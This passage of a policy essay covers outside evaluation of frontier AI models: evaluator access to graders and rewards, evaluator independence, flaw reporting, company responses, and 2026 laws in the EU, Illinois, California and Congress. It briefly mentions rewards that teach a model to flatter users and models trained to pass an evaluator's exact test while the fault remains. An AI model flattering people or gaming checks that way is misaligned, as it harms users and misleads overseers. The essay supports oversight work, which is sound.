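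If the problem is access, the contract's terms matter most. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get whatever they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. Evaluators looking for misspecified objectives should get reward definitions, graders, scored transcripts and intermediate versions by default. Evidence about the target is harder to obtain. The AI Evaluator Forum would let companies withhold customers' sensitive data, which is reasonable, but those data may be the best record of whether a chatbot helps its users. Evaluators could instead recruit volunteers, as researchers did to study Twitter's ranking, and compare the volunteers' experiences with the scores used in training.

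Giving evaluators the right incentives requires independent payment and a right to publish. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says that evaluators should not accept payment that depends on their findings, should have no other significant business with the company, and should be confident of keeping their funding after an unflattering report. Transluce's refusal of payment solves only part of the problem, because OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff and decides on its requests. Charnock and colleagues propose letting developers redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavorable, and having evaluators say when a redaction affects their conclusions.

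Blind spots are a reason to use several evaluators with different backgrounds. If each of four evaluators has a 30% chance of catching a fault the developer missed, and they work independently, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If all four think alike and use the same tests, the chance stays close to 30%. OpenAI's four assessors have different specialties, but they mostly examine different things, so many faults may get only one outside reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators should study AI systems where people use them, because a model that is harmless for drafting emails can be harmful for screening job applicants. The hospital algorithm's fault was of this kind, since its predictions of cost would have been fine for planning a budget.

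More independence won't help an evaluator who repeats a developer's flawed methods, as the Society of Actuaries did. An evaluation should therefore include at least one measure that the developer did not use in training or its own tests, and the report should explain why that measure is closer to the target.

Selective publicity is the hardest cause to address from outside. One remedy is protected flaw reporting, which would let users, researchers and employees report a fault without the risk of being sued, banned or fired. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliation only for embedded evaluators, but people with less access need it at least as much. Facebook, for example, disabled the accounts of the New York University researchers. Reports should also reach other developers. Several companies train on user ratings or automatic tests, so a flaw in one company's reward may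 well exist in another's. The reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared do not share reports by default.

The other remedy is to require companies to respond to outside findings. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and verifying repairs. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies make a senior employee accountable for the response and publish a plan listing the recommendations they will adopt. It would also help if companies had to state whether their staff already knew about the fault, and since when. Over a few years, the answers would show how often insiders and outsiders found the same faults, which researchers need to know to estimate how many remain undiscovered.

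Such a duty could also create a bad proxy. If regulators judge companies by how many findings they close, a company could train its model to pass the evaluator's exact test and leave the faulty reward in place. METR's advice to fix the scoring program instead of punishing the model applies here too. A second evaluator should check the repair with a different test.

### The law in late 2026

Few laws yet require outsiders to examine frontier models, and none of the main ones specifically addresses training objectives. In the European Union, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models as part of their work on systemic risks. Charnock and colleagues quote the relevant appendix, which covers model evaluations but does not give evaluators a right to be present in a developer's offices.

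Illinois has gone further with SB 315, enacted in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to hire an independent auditor every year. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the audits begin in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, so a company could pass while training its models on a misspecified objective that its published framework never mentions. The developer also hires the auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

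California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state approve organizations as independent verifiers but does not require anyone to use them. The state's earlier law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues say the definition is too narrow to include the Hugging Face breach.

The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be assessed every six months by organizations licensed through the Department of Commerce. Kalkar and colleagues still list it as a proposal. Like the Illinois law, it concentrates on catastrophic risks, so it might not cover a reward that taught a model to flatter lonely people, even if that reward did a great deal of harm.
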